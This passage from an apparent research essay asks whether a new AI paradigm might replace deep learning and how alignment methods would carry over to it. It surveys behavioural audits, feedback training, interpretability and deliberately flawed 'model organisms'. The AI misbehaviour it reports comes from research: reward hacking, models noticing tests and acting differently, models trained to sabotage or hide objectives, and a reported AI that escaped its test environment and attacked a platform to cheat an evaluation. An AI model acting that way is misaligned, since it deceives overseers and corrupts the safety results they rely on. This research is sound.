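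Researchers also have a weak incentive to keep a neglected method alive, because they bear the burden themselves, while everybody benefits if the main approach fails. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) reviewed several economic models in which this leads to too little exploration. They then looked for signs of too little exploration in 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020. They picked out the papers on AI, sorted their subject matter into 557 themes, and calculated how evenly the papers were spread over the themes and how different the themes were from one another.

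Diversity rose quickly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017 on two of the three measures. Papers involving companies were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies favoured deep learning and the hardware for it, and did relatively little work on symbolic methods or on search methods that imitate swarms. However, when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations, the gap between companies and the others could have been due to chance in 13 of 18 versions of the test. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

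This is weaker evidence of lock-in than the paper's title suggests. Diversity stopped growing but did not clearly fall. The measure also counts themes, so a neural network for medical scans and one for film recommendations add to diversity even though they use the same method. Measured diversity could therefore have risen while researchers all adopted one method, and something like that may have happened between 2012 and 2017.

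### What is making a switch cheaper

AI systems are now good at the kind of programming work that held capsule networks back. Writing a fast kernel for an unusual operation takes rare expertise, but a computer can check whether the kernel gives the right answers and how long it takes. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes AI agents that plan, write, test and revise software over many steps, while people increasingly specify what they want and verify what they get. Someone in Barham and Isard's position may soon be able to get the missing software written in days. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg go further and suggest using AI to search for chips and algorithms that suit each other, which could avoid the problem that neither is worth building before the other exists.

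Easier access to expertise helps deep learning too. Someone can use an AI assistant to test a strange idea or to make a transformer 5% faster, and the speedup is more likely to bring a return. Schieferdecker also expects new path dependencies as AI systems shape how people produce software. An assistant trained on a million PyTorch programs and only a few hundred for some neuromorphic chip will probably be better at writing PyTorch.

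Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This makes AI assistance affordable for small groups, but a rival to deep learning has to compete with a price that keeps falling. A new system that did the same job as today's LLMs for a tenth of the price would lose its price advantage in about eleven months if LLMs kept getting cheaper at that rate.

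Alternatives are easier to fund now than when the neural chips of the 1990s disappeared. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build systems that learn to predict the physical world. Unconventional AI, a start-up developing brain-inspired chips, raised $475 million in December 2025. That would pay for six to fifteen chip designs at Hooker's estimate of $30–80 million each, though an advanced chip can now cost much more. The leading laboratories spend far more on LLMs, but nobody funded backpropagation on this scale before it worked.

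The two companies would change different parts of the paradigm. LeCun's approach still trains neural networks by backpropagation on ordinary AI chips, so if it succeeds, it would mostly change what networks learn from and what they predict. Unconventional AI aims to replace the chips. Private investors seem willing to fund either change, which weakens the argument that lock-in has closed off the alternatives.

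### A formula for how long an approach will last

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2026 how soon a new paradigm might arrive using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If an approach has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s).

The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the approach's lifetime. Transformers are nine years old. They will last at least twelve years in total only if today falls in the first three quarters of their lifetime, which has a 75% chance, so the chance of a successor within three years is 25%. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16 years old, and the same calculation gives a 25% chance of a successor within a little over five years. The chance of a successor reaches 50% at nine years from now for transformers and 16 years from now for deep learning.

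He argues that even if AI of human-level generality needs a new paradigm, there is a reasonable chance of one appearing within three to five years. He is responding to people who think the need for a new paradigm means such AI must be far off.

The answer depends heavily on which milestone one starts from. The table applies the formula to the other entries in Alexander's list.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | Chance of a successor within three years |
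|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 4% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16% |
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 25% |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 43% |
| Chains of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 60% |

Someone who says that "a new paradigm" is coming within three years could therefore defend any figure from 4% to 60%. Even when people agree on the layer, the figure depends on the start date they choose. Counting deep learning from the 1986 paper on backpropagation instead of from 2010 lowers its figure from 16% to 7%.

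The order of the rows is plausible, since older and broader choices have survived more challenges. The numbers are less trustworthy, because people put a milestone on such a list only after it has proved important, which takes years. Sasha Rush, a researcher who wrote a well-known guide to the transformer, said on the CS224U podcast (2022) that the transformer's value for translation was obvious at once, but that he could not have foreseen how much it would matter elsewhere. A successor to deep learning may already exist in a paper that few people have read.

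Alexander thinks the wait may be shorter than the formula implies, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will soon be doing research too. He also expects a short delay between discovery and use. The first commercially successful product built on transformers came five years after their invention, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

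Another of his arguments suggests the opposite. He writes that laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale, and that if scaling stalls, they will try the proposals they already have. If he is right, the chance of a change in the next few years depends mostly on whether LLMs stall and very little on the transformer's age.

### Byrnes's forecast and what other researchers expect

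Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects superintelligence to come from a system closer to the brain's learning algorithm, not from scaling LLMs. Such a system would raise its own alignment problems. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design can work out how. LLMs, he argues, get much of their ability by imitation. A model that reads X in a certain context in training starts to write X in that context, whereas a person who hears an odd remark may ask what the speaker means.

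His most unusual prediction is that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that LLMs can't, zero to thirty person-years of further research would take it to superintelligence. He expects this mainly because he thinks that the core of intelligence is fairly simple and that a brain-like system would not work well until nearly all the important parts were in place.

Such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but it does happen, as with wheeled suitcases, which took a surprisingly long time to appear.

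Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replies that a weaker version of any new paradigm should come first, and that people would combine it with LLMs for some early benefit. The change might then look like a change in the slope of the existing trend. He adds that progress through the human range takes time even for systems that learn without imitation. He estimates from the published results of DeepMind's Go programs that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players took roughly 30 to 300 times more computing. At the recent growth rate of training computation, such an increase takes about two and a half to four years. A laboratory could achieve it faster by taking over data centres built for LLMs.

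Evolution offers some support for Greenblatt. It works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should work in partial forms. But engineers who copy the finished design may assemble the pieces in a different order, and their partial versions might not work, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece might not move until the last piece is in.

Greenblatt does not assume that LLMs will scale all the way either, so he and Byrnes disagree more about how much warning people would get than about whether a new paradigm will arrive. If Greenblatt is right, alignment researchers will have an early, weaker version of the new system to study. On Byrnes's view, they would have to prepare for a system they can't yet experiment on.

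Many AI researchers seem to share Byrnes's doubts about LLMs, if not his forecast. In a March 2025 survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey predates almost two years of rapid progress, and people who agree that something is missing may still disagree about how much. An older poll is a reason for caution about expert opinion on such questions. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite a 2014 poll, taken two years after AlexNet, in which almost half of the experts expected the route to general AI to run through cognitive science, and 39% chose artificial neural networks.

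People at the companies that depend on the transformer also have doubts about it. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling students that he would bet on another design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. By Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, that would be an enormous gain, but it would change only one of the inner layers and leave neural networks, backpropagation and probably GPUs in place.

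### Two predictions that can be scored

In July 2025 the essay *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* gave a probability of about 75% that a new kind of small model would match GPT-4 at language before 1 February 2026. The model would have a tenth to a hundredth as many weights as GPT-4, or fewer, and could not be adapted or compressed from a larger pretrained model. It would come from research on systems that keep learning as they run. The essay's leading candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had only 27 million weights but had done very well on a set of visual puzzles.

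No such model appeared by the deadline. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The essay's 75% forecast scores 0.56. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and the prediction market that a reader set up stood at 12% soon afterwards, which scores 0.01. A single miss doesn't prove that the forecaster was careless, because someone who says 75% should be wrong one time in four.

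But the critics' reasons have held up. One pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaZero had about as many weights as the puzzle-solving model and also mastered a narrow task, so the model's small size was not unusual. Another reasoned that if the design had been easy to apply to language, its inventors would already have done so.

The other prediction is a wager between Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, then both academic researchers. Rush published the code for the wager's website in March 2022 as *transformers-bet*. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side because he was interested in S4, a rival design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, and because he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

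In October 2022 he told the CS224U podcast that he expected to lose. Training a very large model means planning years ahead, he said, so people avoid big changes even if a better design exists. He also worried that companies would build the transformer into their chips, which would entrench it further.

Other forecasters mostly sided with Frankle. After will_aldred and elifland posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, thirteen users gave Frankle a 72% chance of winning in October 2024, and sixteen gave him 90% by February 2025. *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on Manifold, stood at 64% in the spring of 2026. One trader there had stopped betting on Rush, expecting researchers to give up looking for new designs and work on reinforcement learning instead.

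With less than four weeks to go, Frankle will almost certainly win. The leading companies don't publish their designs in full, but no one has announced a model without attention that beats theirs. The word "Transformer-like" helps him, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of four. The rest use a mechanism that needs less computation and keeps a running memory, similar to the designs Rush was betting on. If this continues, other mechanisms could replace the transformer's attention layers gradually, without a rival design ever beating it, much as Greenblatt expects of new paradigms in general.

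Both cases also offer a rough check on Alexander's formula. When Rush and Frankle made their bet, the transformer was nearly five years old and the bet had nearly five years to run, so the formula would have given each of them an even chance. In July 2025 the transformer was eight years old, and the formula would have put the chance of a successor within six months at about 6%. That is closer to the market's figure than to the essay's, though matching GPT-4 is a lower bar than replacing the transformer. Two cases can't validate a formula, but any underestimate of how long the transformer would last was small in both, and using the formula alone would have produced a better forecast than the essay's.

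### Whether there is time before very capable AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. They give AI a chance of between 35% and 65% of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

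Alexander's formula gives a 10% chance of a successor to the transformer and a 6% chance of a successor to deep learning in the roughly thirteen months left until the end of 2027. Even a successor discovered tomorrow would need software, tuning and a large training run. If the forecasts are right, the first AI that can replace top researchers will very probably be a deep learning system, and most likely some kind of LLM.

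But the forecasts already assume that LLMs, or something close to them, are good enough to become very capable AI. If Byrnes is right and they aren't, very capable AI will arrive later than forecast, and a new paradigm will have more time to arrive first. So the chance that the paradigm will change before then depends on whether LLMs can become very capable without a change. METR's finding that AI may already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic supports the view that they can. Its finding that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement is a reason for doubt, since choosing which strange idea to pursue is largely a matter of judgement.

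AI systems that do research could also bring about the change themselves. Suppose the formula depends on the amount of research rather than the number of years. If AI doubled the pace of research, the thirteen months to the end of 2027 would contain about twenty-six months' worth, and the chance of a successor to the transformer would rise from 10% to 19%. At ten times the pace, it would be 53%. These figures are probably too high, because testing a new paradigm takes chips as well as ideas, and faster researchers don't make a training run shorter. Companies would also have to put some of the extra research into alternatives, when they could use all of it to improve the LLMs they sell.

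The incentives might change once AI researchers have used up the easy improvements to LLMs. Switching away from deep learning would be much easier for an AI system that can write its own kernels, redesign chips and run thousands of small trials than it has been for people so far. A successor to deep learning may therefore be more likely in the few years after very capable AI than in the few years before it. In that case indirect transfer would matter most, because language models would do much of the designing and testing of the successor.

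## Alignment techniques that work on behaviour

If a successor to deep learning arrives, researchers will probably be able to run and retrain it well before they understand how it works inside. Several alignment techniques require little more than the ability to run and retrain a system, because they deal only with its behaviour. Researchers have already carried some of these techniques over from one kind of AI to another.

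### Behavioural evaluations

A behavioural evaluation puts a system in a situation and records what it does. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that runs such tests automatically. A language model called the auditor gets a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target model will help cover up a fraud. The auditor plays the user and simulates the target's surroundings over many turns. A second model, the judge, then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

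The results can depend on details of the set-up. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers filtered a model's training data using forecasts of which examples would cause bad behaviour, then ran 1,500 audits, 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure. Filtering reduced concerning behaviour when conversations could last 30 turns, but not when the limit was 10. With the 10-turn limit, scores on a scale from 1 to 10 were 0.31 above the original model's average of 2.67 with filtering and 0.26 above it without.

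Evaluations seem the easiest alignment work to carry over to a replacement for deep learning, because a tester only has to send inputs to a system and read its outputs. But the auditing tool Petri currently needs a target that converses in text. To use it on a system that steers a robot, someone would have to replace the conversation with a simulator and find a judge that can interpret recordings of movement.

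Behavioural tests also work only if the system behaves in them as it does elsewhere, and language models sometimes notice that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute built a more realistic version of Petri in which the model being tested seems to be working as a coding agent inside an AI company. Models were then much less likely to consider that they might be in a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make tests harder to recognise, along with 70 new scenarios. Developers chose these measures by watching what makes language models suspicious, and another kind of AI might notice different clues.

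Researchers have already applied one older set of tests to a new kind of system. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small grid-shaped worlds for agents that learn by trial and error. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score. In one world, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes, the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns a reward of 47 but a hidden score of only 17, while the long way round earns 41 on both. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, and neither solved the worlds satisfactorily.

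*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested four language models in the same worlds, presented as maps made of text characters. The tests needed almost no changes, but they now measured something different. The 2017 agents had practised in each world, so their failures showed what the reward had taught them. The language models had no such practice and may have read about the tests during pretraining, so their scores depend more on how they interpret a map and a set of instructions.

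### Training from human feedback

Feedback training offers the best historical evidence on transfer, because it began on systems very unlike a chatbot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks, such as a backflip, that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate.

Their method has three parts, which run at the same time. The agent acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then learns by reinforcement to maximise the reward that this network predicts. If the predicted rewards over the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the reward model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is

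e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the reward model scores one response 1 point above another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 73%. A lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

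In Pong, when all the feedback came at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, repeating the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered, and nobody corrected it as the agent's behaviour changed.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added examples of human play to preference learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied preference learning to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

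| | Robots and Atari (2017) | Language model (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| What a person compares | Two short video clips | Four pieces of text |
| Number of comparisons | 700 for robots, 5,500 for Atari | 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries |
| Starting point | A network with random weights | GPT-2, pretrained on web text |
| Reward model | New networks | A copy of the language model with a new final layer |
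| Reinforcement learning algorithm | A2C and TRPO | PPO |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | None | Yes |

The last row is the main addition. An untrained robot controller does nothing worth keeping, but a pretrained language model already writes fluently, and training could ruin that. So Ziegler and colleagues trained the model to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

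Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model gives the answer probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training gives it probability π(y|x). Suppose β is 0.1, the value used for news summaries. Answer A scores 1.0 and is as probable as it was at the start, so it has no penalty. Answer B scores 1.5 but is now a thousand times as probable as it was at the start. Its penalty is 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69, which reduces its score to 0.81, below A's 1.0.

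The penalty keeps the model's answers varied, coherent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In the style experiments, people judged whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, and a model that maximised cheerfulness alone would have written nonsense. The objective has an exact solution, which links feedback training to energy-based models.

The method worked quickly for style. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's more than 85% of the time. It worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Yet people preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news.

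Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Some labellers probably also checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was true. This was reward hacking, which now appeared in language models trained with the same method. The problem behind the endless rallies in Pong also reappeared. About two-thirds of the time, people preferred summaries of Reddit posts from a model trained with continuing feedback to those from a model trained only with feedback on the original model's text.

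Feedback training therefore needs a system whose behaviour people can judge and a way to adjust that system towards a higher score. Christiano and colleagues note that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can make the adjustments. The penalty also requires knowing how probable each answer was before and after training. Language models supply these probabilities directly, but many other systems do not.

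The move took two years, and three researchers, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, worked on both papers. The change was also smaller than it may seem. The tasks, the network design and the pretraining all changed, but both systems were neural networks trained by backpropagation, so only the innermost of the seven layers changed.

Developers now often use a language model instead of human labellers. This is cheaper, but the model must be able to interpret the new system's behaviour and judge it roughly as people would. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three language models rate answers from 25 models. The AI judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A system trained on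 the AI judges' ratings would learn a somewhat different idea of verbosity from people's.

### Older ideas that outlived their methods

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers goals from behaviour. A program observes an expert, such as a driver, and searches for a reward function under which the expert's choices would be best. Many reward functions usually fit, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every choice equally good. The method also needs an expert to observe, so it can't be used for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

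*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes feedback training as a search for a hidden human reward function, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but using preferences instead of demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues present their feedback training method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework in which a human and a robot work together to maximise the human's reward. In this special case, the human can only state preferences. Today's chatbots are therefore trained using the idea of inferring what people want from what they do, but mostly without the original algorithms.

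Impact penalties came later, though they don't depend on language models or even on neural networks. They reduce an agent's reward for every unnecessary change it makes to its surroundings. In another of the gridworlds, the quickest route pushes a box into a spot where nobody can move it. That route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a slightly longer one gets 43 on both. A penalty of more than 2 points for irreversible changes would give the longer route the higher reward.

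A designer has to specify which of an agent's changes count as side effects and what would have happened without the agent. This is easy when the world contains one box. It is harder when the agent is moving a company's database to a new server, because the agent changes almost everything it touches and most of those changes are the purpose of the job. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* includes a database migration among its text scenarios, but its agent has to learn what is dangerous from experience.

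Feedback training uses an objective of the same form, a reward minus a penalty for departing from a baseline. But the baseline is the starting model's choice of words, not the state of the world, so a model can delete a database with little penalty if the starting model would have been likely to write the same commands. Researchers now mainly test for side effects instead of penalising them in training.

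These precedents suggest that under a new paradigm, researchers might still face today's alignment questions but need new answers to many of them. Feedback training is the encouraging exception, because most of its methods survived along with the questions.

### Character training

Developers also shape a model's character by writing principles for how it should behave, then training it on documents and conversations that express them. A pretrained model already connects a word such as "honest" with a vast number of human examples, so a short principle can affect its behaviour in situations that the principles never mention.

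The forum post *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* counts it as good luck that language models learn about human values, and can discuss them with their developers, long before they are capable enough to take over. A system that first learned to act in a simulated world, and only later learned language, might be dangerous before anyone could explain to it what they wanted.

Character training therefore depends heavily on pretraining on human text, the innermost layer of the paradigm. The one-legged robot could learn a backflip from comparisons without any concept of a backflip, but it could not have used a written description. Developers could give the principles to a language model and have it score the robot's behaviour. The robot would then receive only the scores, and would have no written principles to apply to cases the model had not scored.

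Even a language model may express a character in its words but not in its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instructed models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but were no more likely to give in when a user disagreed with them about a moral dilemma. Developers therefore can't confirm that character training has worked by asking the model what it is like. The result doesn't show that character training fails, because an instruction in a prompt is a weaker intervention than training.

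### Deliberately flawed models

To find out whether a safety test works, researchers train a system with a known fault. They call it a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *AuditBench* (2026) tests investigation methods on models with hidden behaviours. In one set-up, Petri held about 318 conversations with each model, and an AI investigator received the 50 that the judge had rated most bizarre or concerning. Another experiment, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that audits by the company can catch models trained to sabotage it openly.

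The safety researcher Tim Hua and colleagues made a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. It writes Python code with type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program uses) during evaluations but not in normal use. The habit is harmless and easy to count, so researchers can use it to check whether a technique makes the model behave as if nobody were testing it.

Such an experiment requires a way to teach the system a particular behaviour and a separate way to measure the result. Neither requires text in principle, though the published examples mostly involve language models. The main doubt, which applies to any kind of system, is that a fault researchers train in on purpose may be shallower and easier to find than one that develops by itself during a long training run.

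### The case for repeating the research on another kind of AI

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Hua concluded that much of the research on language models would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model. He argued that evaluations and tools such as Petri could run on the new system without modification, and that researchers could repeat most recent experiments that don't involve chain of thought. He was also fairly hopeful about some interpretability methods.

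One of his examples is to train the new system to have a hidden objective and see whether a team of auditors can find it. Another is to let it cheat in badly designed training tasks and then check whether it behaves worse elsewhere. Language models could do much of the programming. Even if the results differed, researchers would already know which questions to ask and how to set up the experiments.

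Hua assumes that the new system is at least as capable as today's language models but not vastly superhuman, and that people can train it to do specific things. The alternatives he lists are also fairly close to current AI. They include systems that learn by updating a store of memories, hybrids with symbolic programs, and groups of AIs that are much more capable together than individually. Many of these could still converse in text, so his claim that evaluations need no modification is more plausible for them than for a robot controller.

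A commenter went further, arguing that much alignment research assumes only learning and search, not language models. AI control research, which tries to prevent harm even from a misaligned system by restricting and monitoring it, often assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the same definition. It defines the current paradigm by the scaling of computation and data, the use of learning and search, and improvements in algorithms. Evolution strategies and energy-based models fit this definition, and a neuromorphic system that learned from data probably would too. So the plan could still apply after changes that many people would call a new paradigm. But if AI moved outside the definition, many of the plan's proposals would "no longer be appropriate".

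In the plan, people and AI assistants oversee the system by judging whether its actions are good. Learning matters because training uses those judgements to change the system. If the system were written by hand, programmers would have to turn each judgement into a change to the program themselves.

### Tests that run but predict nothing

Hua's main counterpoint to his own argument is that another kind of AI may generalise differently. A personality test that reliably identifies sycophantic language models, which tell users what they want to hear, might predict nothing about another kind of system. The failure would be easy to miss because the test would still produce a score.

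Researchers have already applied human personality tests to language models. Han and colleagues gave 12 models standard questionnaires, then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on humans, compared with 50% by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links went in the expected direction, and it was the only model clearly above chance.

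Giving a human psychological test to a language model can violate what psychologists call *measurement invariance*. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), a test has this property if the relation between the answers and the underlying trait is the same in both populations. For example, people who agree on a questionnaire that they are talkative usually deny that they are reserved. A language model that tends to agree with everything will accept both statements, so its total score no longer measures talkativeness. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers cannot interpret an AI's score on a human test as they would a person's unless they have checked for invariance.

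But the failure of human questionnaires may have little to do with applying them to language models, because even a questionnaire designed for language models barely predicted their behaviour. Contreras wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the same models' behaviour was only 0.09. For guardedness, on which human raters agreed most, the correlation was −0.14.

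Other evidence is a little more favourable. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a detailed questionnaire could predict behaviour in the same session about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. When the questionnaire and the task took place in separate sessions, the link with sycophancy disappeared, while the links with honesty and social bias barely changed. Questionnaires record how a system describes itself, whereas Petri's judge scores what it does, so Petri might carry over better to a very different system, though that is a guess until someone tries it.

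Evaluations could also test for the wrong failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that future systems could learn to deceive people for reward and to seek power, "if trained like today's most capable models". Many evaluations target these failures. A system trained differently might fail in a way that no existing scenario covers.

To find out whether an old test works on a new kind of AI, researchers would have to compare its scores with behaviour in other settings, across many systems. Even with 25 models, Contreras could only place the correlation for guardedness between −0.49 and 0.16, and at first there might be just one or two systems of the new kind. Researchers could instead train flawed versions of those systems and see which tests detect the flaws. The ability to make such versions may therefore be more useful than a large stock of ready-made tests.

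### Language models as helpers

Petri already requires language models as its auditor and judge, so using it on another kind of AI would be partly indirect transfer. Hua expects language models to help design, train and monitor the new system as well.

In its plan, Google DeepMind calls a similar process *bootstrapping*. People align one AI system, which then helps to align the next one better than people could. Suppose each aligned generation has a 90% chance of producing an aligned successor, and a misaligned generation never produces one. After three handovers, the chance that the latest system is aligned is 0.9³, or about 73%. Outside checks could improve those odds by catching a misaligned generation before it trains the next.

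According to the plan, only an aligned helper offers the full benefit. Restrictions and monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best. Sabotage would also be hard to spot in original research, where nobody knows what the right answer looks like. Hua adds that a helper with no hidden plans could still be a bad one if it claimed success too readily or put little effort into work that people can't easily check.

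Hua describes how an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. A model that behaved like this while testing a successor could corrupt the results even if it had no plan to take over.

Using one language model to check another may not solve the problem. In Contreras's study, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models this is suggestive at best, but it could mean that language models apply a shared standard of good behaviour that people don't, in which case a panel of AI judges could agree and still be wrong.

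How much people need to trust a language model depends on the job they give it. If it adapts an old experiment to a new system, they can run the code and plant known faults to see whether it detects them. If it monitors the new system, they can insert examples of bad behaviour and count how many it reports. If it decides whether the new system is safe to release, its decision is much harder to check in this way. Hua acknowledges that better helpers also bring a risk, because a language model that works diligently on alignment can work just as diligently for someone who only wants to build the new system sooner.

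## Alignment techniques that read a model's internals or its reasoning

Two systems can pass the same behavioural test for different reasons, one because it has the intended goal and the other because it recognised the test. Researchers try to tell them apart by examining their internals. As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. In most current designs, each layer adds its output to a running total for that word, called the *residual stream*, which most interpretability tools read or change.

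### How the tools work

A *linear probe* checks whether the activations contain one particular piece of information. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. They run it on many statements of both kinds, record the activations h at one layer, and look for weights w and a constant b such that the score

w · h + b

is high for false statements and low for true ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the layer holds the information in a simple form, although the model may not use it.

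A probe requires readable internal states, labelled examples, and *stable units*, which are directions or components that keep the same meaning from one input to the next. A system that kept rewriting its own connections as it worked might lack stable units, and a probe trained on it could be useless two months later.

The *logit lens* needs no labels. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to an earlier layer. The result is the word the model would have output if it had stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the method assumes the earlier layer uses the same format as the last one, and reveals correlations, not causes. The *tuned lens* corrects for differences in format by training a small adjustment for each layer.

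*Steering* changes the model's activations. Researchers collect examples of a behaviour, such as flattery, and examples of its opposite, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a vector v. While the model runs, they replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α should suppress the behaviour. Steering needs no gradients, but researchers must be able to overwrite the model's internal states while it runs.

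A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts that nobody has named in advance. It is a small separate network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, f holds the strength of every dictionary entry, and λ sets the penalty for using many entries at once. With luck, each entry, called a *feature*, corresponds to something a person can name. The autoencoder learns by gradient descent, but the system it is used on could have learned in some other way, as long as its activations behave like sums of stable directions.

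In *circuit analysis*, researchers try to find which parts of a model carry out a task and how those parts work together. One standard task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), researchers traced the answer in the small model GPT-2 to particular *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Some heads produce the right name and others suppress the wrong one.

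The main method is *activation patching*, which Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, carry out in three runs. First the model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and answers "basketball", and the researchers save its activations. Then it reads the same prompt with Pelé's name and answers "soccer". In the third run it reads the Pelé prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one activation with the one they saved from the Jordan run. If p is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the effect of that activation is

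(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé).

If the three probabilities were 0.60 for Jordan, 0.05 for Pelé and 0.38 after patching, that one activation would account for 60% of the difference.

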